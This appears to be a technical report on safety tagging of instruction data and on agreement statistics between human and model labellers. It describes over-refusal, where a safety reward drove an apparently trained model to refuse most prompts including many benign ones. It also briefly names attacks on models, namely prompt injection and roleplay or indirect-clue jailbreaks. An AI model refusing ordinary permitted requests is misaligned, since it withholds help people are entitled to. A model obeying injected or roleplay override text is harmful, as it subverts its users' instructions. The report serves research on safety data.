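# Safety Labels for Instruction Data: How Expert Models Compare with Human Raters

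## What a safety tag is and what it is used for

To build a chat assistant, developers first train a language model to continue text from a very large general collection. They then train it further on instruction data, which consists of example user requests, each paired with a response worth imitating. NVIDIA reports using over 18 million samples at this stage for one of its open models (*Nemotron 3 Nano*, 2025). In a collection of that size, some requests will ask for help with something harmful, and some responses will give it.

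A safety tag is a label on a prompt (the user's request), a response or a whole conversation that records whether it is safe under a stated policy. Some tags also include the category or severity of harm. Human raters can assign tags, and increasingly models can too.

### From a conversation to a stored tag

Suppose a dataset contains the request "My flatmate keeps her diary in a locked box. How do I open it without her finding out?" The response declines to help and suggests talking to the flatmate. Suppose also that the developer's policy counts as unsafe any request for help in reading another person's private papers without consent, and any response that gives such help. A rater compares the request with that rule, marks it unsafe and picks the category "privacy". Three models then read the response and vote that it is safe. The stored record might look like this:

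| Field | Value | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt tag | unsafe | human rater |
| Harm category | privacy | human rater |
| Response tag | safe | vote of three models |
| Refusal | yes | vote of three models |
| Conversation tag | unsafe | follows from the prompt tag |
| Policy | house rules, version 3 | developer |

Real records look much the same. In a sample entry from *IndicGuard* (Bramhecha, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026), a safety dataset for Indian languages, a human supplied the prompt label and a "jury" of language models supplied the response label. The entry has no field for the policy version. Without one, anyone who reuses the data after the rules have changed has to work out which rules each tag reflects.

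The diary example gets two different tags because the request is harmful and the refusal isn't. If the response had explained how to pick the lock, only the response and refusal fields would change. A harmless request can also get a harmful response, such as an answer to a question about headaches that includes a dangerous dose.

Whether a whole conversation counts as unsafe depends on the labeling convention, and that choice can affect models trained on the labels. For *AEGIS2.0*, Ghosh, Varshney and colleagues (2025) had people label entire dialogues and applied the majority label to the prompt as well. If that label was safe, they also applied it to the response. If it was unsafe, three language models judged the response separately, since the request alone might have been unsafe. A guard model (a model trained to classify prompts or responses as safe or unsafe) was substantially better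 at judging responses when trained on these separate labels instead of the dialogue-level ones.

A prompt's safety tag often differs from the tags on the responses to it. In *Separating Prompt Harmfulness from Interaction Safety via Partial Generation*, Mishra, Aggarwal and colleagues (2026) gave about 6,000 prompts to seven open models and compared each prompt's label with a label for each response. The two matched on 50.46% of 41,944 pairs, barely better than chance. About 53% of the prompts were labelled malicious, but only 3.66% of the responses were harmful. Part of that gap comes from definitions. Of the 3,178 prompts labelled malicious, only 520 came from a source where the label means a harmful request. In the others it means prompt injection, which is text written to override a model's instructions, and a model can ignore an injection without refusing anything. The differences between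 models generalize better than the overall gap. At least one model responded harmfully to 509 of the prompts, but all seven did so for only 18, and a prompt tag can't predict that variation.

### Every tag presupposes a policy

The diary request is unsafe only because a rule about private papers exists. Developers write such rules differently. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025), from Alibaba's Qwen Team, lists nine harm categories, one of which applies only to prompts. Ghosh and colleagues use 12 core categories and nine finer ones. OpenAI's *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (2025) groups safety prompts under four headings for presentation, and more than half of the prompts fall under "illicit". Singh, Doshi and colleagues note in *Nemotron 3.5 Content Safety Moderator* (2026) that the field has no common standard for harm categories, which makes it hard to pool datasets.

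Datasets also differ in where they set the boundary between safe and unsafe. The Qwen guard models have a middle level, "controversial", for content whose harmfulness depends on context or on the application. Users can count controversial items as unsafe (strict mode) or as safe (loose mode). On prompts from the first Aegis dataset, the largest Qwen guard scored 91.4 in strict mode and 76.0 in loose mode, on a scale to 100 that penalises both missed unsafe items and false alarms. On OpenAI's moderation dataset, it did better in loose mode, scoring 81.3 compared with 68.8 in strict mode. Only the treatment of controversial items changed between modes, so much of the apparent error on either dataset is a difference in policy.

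### Uses, and the price of a wrong tag

The simplest use of a safety tag is filtering. *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026) describes how this was done for Apertus, an open model trained in Switzerland. Volunteers labelled samples of the instruction data, developers tested several classifiers against those labels, and the best one labelled the full dataset.

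Filtering by safety label can remove most of a dataset. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) describes the cleaning of two well-known sets of preference pairs, in which each prompt has a "chosen" response for the model to favour and a "rejected" one to avoid. The cleaning kept only pairs that GPT-4o-mini judged to have a safe chosen response and an unsafe rejected one, which left 10,931 of 92,840 pairs. In one of the sets, GPT-4o-mini judged 82.2% of the chosen responses unsafe. Some of those judgements may be wrong, but the high figure has a simple explanation, which is that the original raters had marked the safer of two responses even when both were unsafe. One chosen response helped a user who wanted to hide a licence plate in order to steal petrol. If a filter misses a response like this, training on it rewards the model for complying where the developer wanted a refusal.

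Tags also help developers choose good refusals to train on. For Nemotron 3 Nano, NVIDIA took prompts already tagged unsafe, added wrappers that steer the responding model toward a suitable refusal (for self-harm, one that mentions helplines), and ran a safety classifier over the results. In *GR-SAP* (2026), a guard model finds unsafe responses to harmful requests, and rewriting those responses as refusals made the trained model safer than removing them did. Few such examples may be needed. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) cites earlier work in which a model whose training data contained about 5% refusals responded safely to about 95% of toxic prompts.

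The same sensitivity presumably works in the other direction. If a labeller marks harmless requests as unsafe and the developer pairs them with refusals, a small share of mistakes could teach a model to refuse ordinary questions. To guard against that, the data in *Safety for Whom?* (2026) include 11,955 benign requests that look dangerous, and the guard model WildGuard checks both the request and the answer before a pair is added. When the developer only deletes flagged items, wrongly flagging a safe item does less harm, though the losses add up. *Beyond Safe Data*, a 2026 study of pretraining data rather than instruction data, found that removing everything related to unsafe content improved safety but severely harmed the model's usefulness.

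Guard models need many tags for their own training. *HaloGuard 2.0* (2026) describes a corpus of 478,532 tagged prompt-response pairs, in which each unsafe response also has an "onset", the point where the harm begins. Of the 144,721 unsafe responses, only 3,122 contain any safe text before that point. A guard trained on such data can do well by judging the prompt and ignoring the response, and it would learn this shortcut even if every tag were correct.

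A guard that errs toward caution blocks people who did nothing wrong. When Mishra and colleagues withheld the response from four of their fine-tuned classifiers, more than half of the interactions those classifiers flagged were safe.

Finally, a tag can serve as a reward in reinforcement learning, where a model produces responses, receives a score for each and shifts toward those that scored well. The Qwen Team tried a reward of 1 when its guard classified both the model's reasoning and its answer as safe, and 0 otherwise. After training, the model's refusal rate without visible reasoning rose from 12.9% to 96.6%. The test set held 2,000 harmful prompts and 210 benign ones, so most of those refusals were defensible, but if the rate covers the whole set, the model must also have refused well over half of the benign prompts. A second reward used tags that were no more accurate, but it added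 a score for helpfulness and a penalty for refusing. Refusals fell to 5.3%, and WildGuard still classified 98.1% of the responses as safe, although a large general model put the figure at 86.5%.

Even a correct tag describes an item's content, not its effect on a model. *DataShield* (2026) reports severe safety losses in a Qwen model after fine-tuning on the ordinary instruction dataset Alpaca, but no obvious loss in a Llama model fine-tuned on the same data. *Follow the Gradient* (2026) therefore ranks training examples by how closely their effect on a model's weights resembles that of known unsafe responses, regardless of how the text reads.

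### Two kinds of expert model

In this report, an expert model is a model that assigns labels. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) describes two kinds. The first is a conventional safety classifier, which developers train on thousands of examples labelled under a policy. The classifier does not receive the written policy, so it infers the rule from the labelled examples and must be retrained when the rule changes. The second kind receives the policy and the content together, reasons about how the policy applies, and returns a decision, so a developer can change the rule about diaries, for example, by editing a sentence in the policy.

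Any capable general model can do this second job. Mishra and colleagues asked Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite only whether each response complied with a malicious intent. Some specialised models now do it too. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-safeguard specifically to label content under a supplied policy, and the guard that Singh and colleagues built has default categories but also accepts a custom policy. OpenAI concedes that the older kind of classifier, trained on tens of thousands of good labels, can still outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, which is also slower and needs more computing power.

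### Early pipelines

Machine tagging of instruction data began with topics. In *#InsTag*, Lu, Yuan and colleagues (2023) had ChatGPT describe the intentions behind user requests, merged its noisy output into about 6,600 tags, and used them to pick 6,000 varied and complex examples for fine-tuning. They considered tagging by hand in that much detail infeasible for large datasets. GPT-4 reviewed 4,000 of the tagging results, and human annotators reviewed 40. This work did not concern safety, but it is still common for a model to tag everything and people to check a small sample.

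A year later, Xu, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *MAGPIE*, applied a guard model to instruction data at a much larger scale. They gave Llama 3 only the marker that opens a user's turn. Because the model was trained to continue text in chat format, it wrote a plausible user request, which they fed back to it to get a response. They repeated this to produce 4 million pairs, then used Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 2, to tag them for safety. It flagged under 1% of them.

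The low count could reflect either clean data or a guard model that misses unsafe content, and the safety analysis relies on only one such model. The unsafe share also depends on which categories the policy includes. In the larger set, of 3 million pairs, the flagged shares add up to about 0.87%. Of this, 0.64 points fall under "specialized advice", which covers financial, medical and legal advice along with claims that dangerous things are safe. Without that category, the unsafe share would drop to about 0.23%. Xu and colleagues also offer eight measures for filtering the data, such as length, difficulty and quality, but the safety tag isn't among them. They used the tag to describe the dataset and left it to users to remove the flagged items.

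### Why developers automate

Scale is the most obvious reason to label with a model instead of people. Ghosh and colleagues employed 12 annotators and collected at least three labels per item, for a total of 86,736. The same practice would have required 12 million labels for Magpie's data. Mishra and colleagues had two people label 1,050 pairs, found that the model's labels agreed with theirs well enough, and used the model to label the other 40,000 or so.

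Singh and colleagues note that safety labelling costs substantially more per example than most language annotation because it calls for specialised judgement, often from trained reviewers. Model labels also cost money. *GLiGuard* (2026) reduces this cost by having GPT-4.1 assign harm categories only to items already tagged unsafe.

Speed matters most when rules change. OpenAI says its internal policy-reading model lets it update a safety policy in production faster than it could retrain a classifier. A human team would have to learn the new rule and then recheck the old items.

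The last reason is the welfare of the raters. Safety data contain material that is unpleasant to read all day, and Singh and colleagues list the duty of care toward annotators as one difficulty in producing such data. They also use models to write examples that would be unsafe for annotators to write.

### Agreement, correctness and the right policy

All four are good reasons to want model labels, but none of them is evidence that the labels are good. Whether they are good depends on the answers to three questions that are easy to confuse.

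If two labellers both mark the diary request unsafe, they agree. Agreement is fairly easy to measure, but it doesn't show that the tag is correct under the policy. Both labellers can misread the rule, or skim the request and react to the word "locked". Checking whether the tag is correct means comparing it with the written rule. *CourtGuard* (2026) does this with existing human labels, using rules from the industry consortium MLCommons. It lists a response that helps a user find dealers in stolen car parts, which raters had marked safe, and harmless, factual responses that raters had marked unsafe. Some of these labels look like mistakes, but others may not be, since the raters were not necessarily following MLCommons' rules.

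People may also disagree with the policy itself. Suppose the person asking about the diary is the parent of a missing teenager. A labeller who applies the rule as written will correctly tag the request unsafe, but many people would say the rule is wrong.

Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, draw a similar distinction among the causes of disagreement. Labellers may make mistakes, such as judging the prompt when the instructions ask about the response. The wording may be ambiguous, as when it is unclear whether a ban on offensive language covers a quotation in a history lesson. Or people may hold different values. Mistakes call for better training and quality control, ambiguity for clearer wording, and a clash of values for deliberation about whose view should count. A majority vote, the usual remedy, treats all three alike.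 The causes are hard to separate in practice, as Oesterling and colleagues acknowledge, because clarifying a vague rule often means choosing between the values of the people who read it differently.

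## How agreement between labellers is measured

Suppose two labellers tag the same 1,000 prompts under the same policy. Both mark the same 40 prompts unsafe. The first labeller alone marks another 10, the second alone marks another 50, and neither marks the remaining 900.

| | Second: unsafe | Second: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First: unsafe | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| First: safe | 50 | 900 | 950 |
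| Total | 90 | 910 | 1,000 |

Percent agreement is the share of items on which the two tags match, here (40 + 900) / 1,000 = 94%. This figure is less reassuring than it looks because most of it comes from prompts that neither labeller flagged. Someone who marked all 1,000 prompts safe without reading them would agree with the first labeller 95% of the time.

### Correcting for chance

Cohen's kappa, a coefficient for two labellers who tag the same items, discounts the matches that chance alone would produce. To estimate those, imagine that each labeller keeps flagging at their usual rate but picks the items at random. The first labeller marks 5% of prompts unsafe and the second marks 9%. At those rates, both would choose "unsafe" on 0.05 × 0.09 = 0.45% of prompts and both would choose "safe" on 0.95 × 0.91 = 86.45%, so chance agreement is 86.9%. Then:

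kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

kappa = (0.94 − 0.869) / (1 − 0.869) ≈ 0.54

The denominator of kappa is the most agreement beyond chance that any two labellers could reach, and these two reached 54% of it. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than expected by chance.

The agreement expected by chance depends on a modelling assumption, and Artstein and Poesio (2008) compare several in *Inter-Coder Agreement for Computational Linguistics*. Scott's pi pools the two labellers' tags, so in the example it assumes that both flag 7% of prompts. This gives a pi of 0.539, close to the kappa of 0.542. Artstein and Poesio prefer pi for the most common situation, in which developers measure agreement on a small shared sample and then give each remaining item to a single labeller.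 If some labellers habitually flag more than others, an item's tag depends partly on who received it. Pi counts all of that difference as unreliability, while kappa counts only part of it.

McHugh, writing about medical research, raises the more basic objection that kappa assumes labellers guess on every item. Trained labellers rarely do, so kappa may understate how much they agree.

### More labellers, missing tags and ordered levels

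Many safety datasets have three or more tags per item. Fleiss' kappa deals with this by counting matching pairs. For an item with n tags, u of them unsafe and s of them safe:

agreement on the item = [u(u − 1) + s(s − 1)] / [n(n − 1)]

Fleiss' kappa scores each item by the share of labeller pairs whose tags match, so a 2–1 split among three labellers scores 1/3 and a 4–1 split among five scores 0.6. The mean over all items is the observed agreement. Chance agreement is the sum of each category's squared share of all the tags. The rest follows Cohen's formula, although Artstein and Poesio point out that Fleiss' kappa is really an extension of Scott's pi. Every item must have the same number of tags, but they need not come from the same people.

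Real projects often break that requirement, because raters leave or skip items. Krippendorff's alpha allows for missing tags and any number of labellers. Its formula uses disagreement:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement / expected disagreement)

Observed disagreement is the average mismatch between tags on the same item. Expected disagreement is the average mismatch between tags drawn from the whole dataset, regardless of item. For plain safe/unsafe tags, alpha differs from Fleiss' kappa only by a small correction for sample size, and in the worked example it is again 0.54. James (2026) equates alpha for two labellers with Cohen's kappa in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to choosing among these coefficients, but Artstein and Poesio's derivation shows that alpha approaches Scott's pi.

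Alpha can also treat some disagreements as less serious than others. With the Qwen guard models' three levels, a disagreement between "safe" and "unsafe" is worse than one between "safe" and "controversial", so a developer could set the distance between opposite ends at 1 and between neighbouring levels at 0.5. Weighted kappa does the same for two labellers. The effect can be small. In Artstein and Poesio's example, with 12 disagreements among 100 items, giving six of them half weight raises kappa only from 0.80 to 0.82, because the weights also lower the expected disagreement. Different distances give different values for the same tags, so a published alpha is hard to interpret without them.

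Alpha is undefined when all the tags are identical, because expected disagreement is then zero. This happened in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues, 2026), in which six general models judged responses to about 350 queries. On queries seeking advice or automated decisions, GPT-4o-mini gave every response the same safety verdict in all six languages. This perfect consistency is not evidence that the model can tell a safe response from an unsafe one.

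### Scores against a reference label

Kappa and alpha treat all labellers equally. When one set of tags serves as the reference, developers usually report precision and recall instead. If the first labeller's tags are the reference, 40 of the second labeller's 90 flags match it, so precision is 40/90 = 44%. The reference has 50 unsafe prompts, and the second labeller found 40 of them, so recall is 40/50 = 80%. Low precision means that many of the flags are false alarms, and low recall means that many unsafe prompts were missed.

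F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low. Here it is 57%. If the labellers swap roles, precision becomes 80% and recall 44%, but F1 doesn't change. It can therefore also measure how well two equals agree on the unsafe class, using a formula that *Better to be in agreement than in bad company*, a comparison of agreement statistics, sets out:

F1 = 2 × both unsafe / (2 × both unsafe + first alone + second alone)

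F1 = 80 / (80 + 10 + 50) ≈ 57%

F1 is calculated without the 900 prompts that both labellers marked safe. Adding 10,000 more prompts that both marked safe would raise percent agreement to 99.5% but leave F1 at 57%.

When there are several harm categories, developers can calculate F1 for each and average the scores, as *Evaluating human versus machine learning performance in classifying research abstracts* does for academic subjects. This gives rare and common categories equal weight.

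### The effect of the base rate

Suppose the two labellers disagree on as many prompts as before, 10 one way and 50 the other, but agree that 470 are unsafe and 470 are safe. Percent agreement is still 94%, but chance agreement falls to about 50% and kappa rises from 0.54 to 0.88. McHugh gives two cases from medicine that show a similar contrast. Agreement is about 94% in both, but kappa is 0.85 in one and 0.555 in the other.

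Kappa can also change when a labeller's error rates stay fixed. The second labeller flags 80% of the prompts that the first labels unsafe and 5.3% of those that the first labels safe. If half the prompts in the dataset were unsafe, the same rates would lower percent agreement from 94% to 87% but raise kappa from 0.54 to 0.75 and precision from 44% to 94%.

In *COMPORCA*, Glass and Miron (2026) compared a model's labels with human ones for whether a response fulfils the request, a question related to whether it is safe. On a sample in which the model had flagged half the responses, the two sets of labels matched on 92.0% of items, with a kappa of 0.840. Reweighting the labels to match the full dataset, where flagged responses are rare, raised agreement to 97.2% but lowered kappa to 0.439.

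Labellers can't be ranked fairly by coefficients from datasets with different base rates, because the same labeller may have a kappa of 0.84 on a balanced test set and 0.44 on unfiltered data. A fair comparison has both labellers rate the same items, or at least reweights the results to the same mix of items. *Reliability without Validity*, a 2026 study of 21 model judges, found that percent agreement exceeded kappa by an average of 38.6 points on one benchmark and 10.2 on another, which shows how much the dataset matters. Its benchmarks mostly concern the quality of answers, not their safety.

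Some researchers therefore replace kappa. For deliberately skewed validation sets, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) instead reports percent agreement, PABAK and Gwet's AC1. For two categories, PABAK assumes that chance agreement is always 50%. AC1's estimate of chance agreement shrinks as one category becomes dominant. The table shows each measure for the original example, the balanced version, and a second labeller who marks everything safe.

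| Measure | Original example | Half unsafe | Second labeller marks all safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 94% | 94% | 95% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.54 | 0.88 | 0 |
| PABAK | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.88 | 0.95 |
| F1 on the unsafe class | 57% | 94% | 0% |

The last column is a good reason not to rely on PABAK or AC1 alone for safety tags, since both give their highest score to a labeller who never tags anything as unsafe. Artstein and Poesio accept that kappa can be low even when most tags are correct, but argue that this is appropriate because a reliable labeller must be able to distinguish the categories, including the rare one. They also show that when unsafe items are rare and disagreements are few, kappa is close to the share of one labeller's unsafe tags that the other confirms. This is why kappa (0.54) is close to F1 (0.57) in the example.

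When data are skewed, kappa and alpha can depend on a handful of tags. When Vishnubhotla and colleagues' six models judged whether English responses to violent or criminal queries were refusals, they agreed 95.47% of the time and alpha was 0.90. On the advice queries, where refusals were rare, they agreed 99.77% of the time but alpha was 0.40. Alpha was 0.60 for Arabic translations of the advice pairs and 0.05 for Telugu, with over 99% agreement in both. Vishnubhotla and colleagues recommend reporting both raw and chance-corrected agreement. For safe/unsafe tags, publishing the four counts would be better still, since readers can calculate every measure in the table from them.

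### "Moderate" and "substantial"

Papers often describe kappa values in words, usually on a scale that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977. It calls values up to 0.2 slight, up to 0.4 fair, up to 0.6 moderate, up to 0.8 substantial, and anything higher almost perfect. *Reliability and validity of a nutrition and physical activity environmental self-assessment*, which uses the scale in a study of a childcare questionnaire, reports that Landis and Koch called the scale arbitrary. They did not base its limits on evidence about how much agreement is good enough.

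Other scales are stricter. Artstein and Poesio describe a convention from content analysis, the systematic coding of texts, that treats values above 0.8 as good and values between 0.67 and 0.8 as supporting only tentative conclusions. Krippendorff, whose work gave rise to the convention, later called even 0.8 a low standard. McHugh considers anything below 0.60 inadequate, and *Evaluating inter-rater reliability* reports that McHugh's scale rates 0.60 to 0.79 as "moderate". McHugh argues, in part, that a kappa of 0.61 would mean almost 40% of the data is faulty. This confuses kappa with percent agreement. In the worked example, the labellers differ on only 6% of prompts, but kappa is 0.54.

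The same kappa can sound stronger or weaker depending on the scale used. *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026) compares three model judges with a human consensus on responses to users showing signs of psychosis. It describes kappas of 0.75 and 0.68 as substantial and 0.56 as moderate. On McHugh's scale, the first two would be moderate and the third weak. The study chose kappa over F1 because it considered kappa robust to imbalance. Kappa corrects for chance agreement, but its value, and therefore the word used to describe it, still depends on the base rate. In the worked example, the labellers' agreement goes from "moderate" to "almost perfect" when only the mix of prompts changes.

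How much agreement is enough depends on the purpose. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) suggests an alpha of at least 0.2 among human raters, because its test requires only that they share some signal that a model could preserve. A developer who plans to delete every flagged item based on a single labeller's judgement would want much higher agreement.

### Small validation samples

Developers usually check labels on a few hundred items or fewer, so the coefficient they calculate is an estimate. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of plausible values for the coefficient on the larger set of items from which the sample came. McHugh gives an approximate formula, in which N is the number of items:

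standard error = √[observed agreement × (1 − observed agreement) / N] / (1 − chance agreement)

The interval runs from 1.96 standard errors below kappa to 1.96 above it. For the worked example with 1,000 prompts, that is 0.43 to 0.65. With only 100 prompts in the same proportions, it would be 0.19 to 0.90, a range from "slight" to "almost perfect" agreement, and the labellers would agree on only four unsafe prompts. If half of the 100 prompts were unsafe and agreement were still 94%, the interval would be 0.79 to 0.97. The number of unsafe items affects precision more here than the total number of items, and the formula becomes unreliable when there are very few unsafe items.

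Many researchers use the bootstrap instead. They draw items from their own sample at random, with replacement, until they have a new sample of the same size, then recalculate kappa. They repeat this many times to see how much kappa varies. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (Tang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a study of agents that operate phones, two experts classified the agents' actions as safe, unsafe or not useful. Kappa was 0.781 on 158 representative outputs, with an interval of 0.685 to 0.866, and 0.748 on 40 borderline outputs, with an interval of 0.570 to 0.910. The second result is compatible with much worse agreement, even though the two kappas are similar.

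Percent agreement needs a confidence interval too, although McHugh sees little need for one. Two people who labelled 150 of Glass and Miron's items agreed on 96.7% of them, with a confidence interval of 92.4% to 98.6%.

A random sample must be large when unsafe items are rare. Artstein and Poesio cite Krippendorff's advice that every category should be common enough to produce at least five matches by chance. That takes about 1,000 items if both labellers flag 7% of them, and 50,000 if both flag 1%. The practical alternative is to include extra items that are likely to be unsafe and then reweight the results, as Glass and Miron did.

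### Agreement without correctness

Two labellers can agree and both be wrong, for example if both misread the rule about diaries. Suppose a specialist reviews the worked example and finds that 30 of the 900 prompts that both labellers passed are unsafe. Percent agreement is still 94% and kappa still 0.54, because neither calculation uses the specialist's decisions. If the specialist also confirms the 40 joint flags and judges 20 of the 60 disputed prompts unsafe, the dataset contains 90 unsafe prompts. Both labellers missed 30 of these, or a third, and a review of only the disputed prompts would not find them.

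If the policy allows only one correct tag per item, at least one labeller is wrong on each of the 60 disputed prompts, so at least 3% of the 2,000 tags are wrong. Agreement doesn't set a similar upper limit on errors, because both labellers can choose the same wrong tag. Artstein and Poesio give the example of two witnesses to the same event who share a prejudice and are both mistaken.

Labellers who share instructions or habits are more likely to agree on a wrong label. Glass and Miron's two annotators reached a kappa of 0.933, but both worked from a codebook that one of them had written. That is good evidence that people can apply the codebook consistently, as Glass and Miron acknowledge, but it doesn't show whether the codebook's distinctions are correct. Repeating a model's judgement has a similar limit, because repetition can't remove an error that the model makes every time.

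Adding more model judges doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), all four model judges were more lenient than the stricter of two clinicians on the same 50 medical responses, but whether the models were wrong depends on which clinician one trusts. The study's author and the stricter clinician agreed on 47 of the 50, with a kappa of 0.88, while the two clinicians' kappa was only 0.47. The author attributes part of that low figure to the skewed labels, but AC1 for the same pair was only 0.50, so most of the disagreement seems to be real. If the study had measured only the agreement between its author and the stricter clinician, its human labels would have looked much more reliable than they were.

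### The ceiling on agreement with a majority

Model labels are often scored against the majority vote of several raters. Omar and colleagues point out that individual raters also depart from the majority. Even a good human rater would therefore score below 100%, by an amount that depends on the task, so 100% is a misleading target for a model.

Suppose competent raters all agree on 700 of 1,000 items and split 60 to 40 on each of the other 300. A new rater from the same group who makes no mistakes will match the majority of a very large panel on all 700 clear items and on 60% of the others, for a score of 88%. Against a panel of only three, the same rater's expected score falls to about 86%, because the majority of such a small panel will sometimes favour the less popular view.

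Errors in the reference labels also limit the score that an accurate labeller can get. If three raters are each right 90% of the time and err independently, their majority label is right 97.2% of the time. A labeller who was always right would therefore score 97.2%, losing 2.8 points because of the panel's mistakes.

A human baseline can also be too high. If the rater in the first example were on the panel of three, their own vote would count towards the majority, and their expected score would be about 93% instead of 86%. For a fair comparison with a model, the panel has to exclude the rater being scored.

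These figures describe a typical rater. A model can exceed them, and James warns against treating human agreement as a hard limit on machine performance. In the first example, a model that always chose the more popular tag would match the very large panel on every item and the panel of three on about 89% of items. A model that scores higher than a human rater may therefore be better at predicting the majority's choice without being better at applying the policy.

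Human raters can disagree so much on safety questions that the highest agreement a model could reach with them is well below 100%. Omar and colleagues report an alpha of only 0.20 among the human raters of DICES-350, a set of safety ratings for chatbot conversations. They therefore test whether adding a model to a human panel preserves the panel's agreement, instead of measuring how close the model comes to a perfect score. This test allows for ordinary human disagreement, but Omar and colleagues note that no test based on human labels can detect a bias the model and the raters share.

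## Human safety labels and why raters disagree

The alpha of 0.20 among DICES-350's raters is at the low end of a wide range. On some other safety tasks, people who follow a written policy agree on almost everything. Following a labelling project from start to finish makes the gap easier to understand.

### From a manual to a final label

A project first turns its policy into a manual that a rater can apply in a minute or two. For the diary request, the manual would have to state whether a worried parent counts as an exception, and whether the rater should judge the request, the response or both.

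In *Reasoning Shield* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025), three AI safety researchers labelled reasoning traces, the working notes that some models write before they answer. These labels resemble safety labels on responses, but the texts are much longer. The manual defined a trace as harmful if it contained usable instructions, potentially harmful if it hinted at a dangerous method without the details needed to carry it out, and safe otherwise. The researchers read the manual together, then each labelled the same 50 trial items alone. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.71. They discussed their differences until kappa reached 0.80 before starting on the real data.

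A trial batch like this (a calibration round) exposes unclear rules before they affect thousands of items. But the raters had already discussed these items, so the kappa of 0.80 mostly reflects the outcome of that discussion rather than how well three people agree when they work alone. Some raters may have given way once they knew what the others thought. Deference is a real possibility here because one rater had over ten years of research experience and the other two had over two.

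A better test is whether the raters agree on new items. Kappa was 0.72 for a pilot dataset and 0.75 for the final test set, both below the 0.80 reached after discussion. With only 50 trial items, 0.71 and 0.75 are too close to tell apart, so it's unclear whether calibration improved independent agreement at all. Even the later figures may not reflect fully independent ratings, because Li and colleagues write that they calculated them from the final consensus labels. If everyone had settled on the same label for every item, kappa would be 1, so the data presumably mix original and revised labels. A project can avoid this problem by saving each rater's first answer before discussion.

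In *Guarding with Judgment*, He, Cheng and colleagues (2026) had two of five annotators initially label each item without seeing each other's decisions and without help from a language model. The ban on models matters because a rater who copies a chatbot's verdicts is supplying model labels presented as human. If a developer then uses those labels to test a model, the score will partly measure how well models agree with one another. Such a ban is hard to enforce when raters work remotely, and a check for suspiciously fast work won't necessarily catch someone who takes the time to consult a chatbot.

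The simplest way to adjudicate disagreements among three raters is a majority vote. He and colleagues had only two labels per item, so they used a more elaborate method. For each disputed item, a sixth annotator and a language model each proposed a label. Three annotators who had not labelled the item then voted on the proposals without knowing who had made which. This prevents seniority from influencing the vote, but the final labels are not purely human because a model made one of the two proposals.

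The last step is to audit the finished labels, including those on which everyone agreed. A separate model had labelled every item in this project. The two human raters agreed on 23,787 items, and the model differed from them on 932 of these. Those 932 items also went to adjudication, though a review of human disagreements alone would have skipped them.

Some projects also drop unresolved items. Li and colleagues excluded items from their test set if no two experts could agree. The remaining labels are more dependable, but the test set is easier than the data a labeller would see in practice.

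### How much people agree

He and colleagues collected initial labels for 27,819 items, some of them with images. The labels are decisions about how to handle a request or a drafted answer, not safety tags. The options are to allow it, add a warning, ask for more information first ("review"), or refuse. The two annotators chose the same action 85.51% of the time, with a kappa of 0.755.

Most of the disagreements were mild. One annotator chose "allow" and the other "refuse" on only 82 items, or 0.3%, while "allow" against "warn" accounted for 36% of all disagreements. Merging "allow" with "warn" and "review" with "refuse" makes the labels closer to a safe/unsafe tag and raises agreement to 91.8%. Chance-corrected agreement rises only to about 0.78, because two categories produce more matches by chance than four.

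Annotators disagreed most on the middle categories, "warn" and "review". When at least one annotator chose either action, the other chose the same one only 57% of the time. He et al. report 91% agreement between the two actions, but this counts only items where both annotators chose one of them.

In *CourtGuard*, three raters applied one written policy to nine sets of model responses, most of them produced by different attack methods. The reported kappas range from 0.475 to 1.0. For the two sets with a kappa of 1.0, accuracy figures elsewhere in the paper imply that the raters marked every response in one set safe and every response in the other unsafe, in which case kappa is undefined. Without these two sets, the highest kappa is 0.893 and the average falls from 0.786 to 0.725.

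Two of the low kappa scores have different causes. For an attack that tells the model to play an unrestricted character, the raters were unanimous on 92% of responses, but kappa was only 0.527. If all three raters labelled every response, these figures imply that only about 6% of the tags fell in the rarer class, so a few splits were enough to lower kappa. For an attack that hides its purpose behind indirect clues, kappa was 0.475 because the raters found the responses hard to judge, and they were unanimous on only 64% of them.

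Raters did much better on artificial spoken dialogues in *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), where researchers had created unsafe versions. Five raters judged each dialogue without knowing its intended label, and alpha was 0.85 for safety and 0.92 for severity. They caught about 97% of the unsafe dialogues but also flagged roughly 15% of the safe ones, possibly because the procedure encouraged them to look for harm. If raters with the same error rates labelled 1,000 dialogues, of which only 10 were unsafe, they would flag about 10 unsafe dialogues and 149 safe ones, so more than nine in ten of their flags would be wrong. Raters who saw mostly safe material might become less suspicious, but high agreement on a test set doesn't guarantee this.

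| What people labelled | Raters per item | Chance-corrected agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial spoken dialogues (*LALM-as-a-Judge*) | 5 | 0.85 |
| Responses to attacks (*CourtGuard*) | 3 | 0.475 to 0.893, without the two one-sided sets |
| Handling of requests and answers (He and colleagues) | 2 | 0.755 |
| Model reasoning, final test set (Li and colleagues) | 3 | 0.75 |
| Provocative chatbot conversations (DICES-350) | over 100 | 0.20 |

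The studies use different coefficients and different mixes of items, so the table can't be used to rank the raters. It does help narrow down the causes of disagreement. Item difficulty matters, because agreement varied between sets in *CourtGuard* even though the raters and their policy stayed the same.

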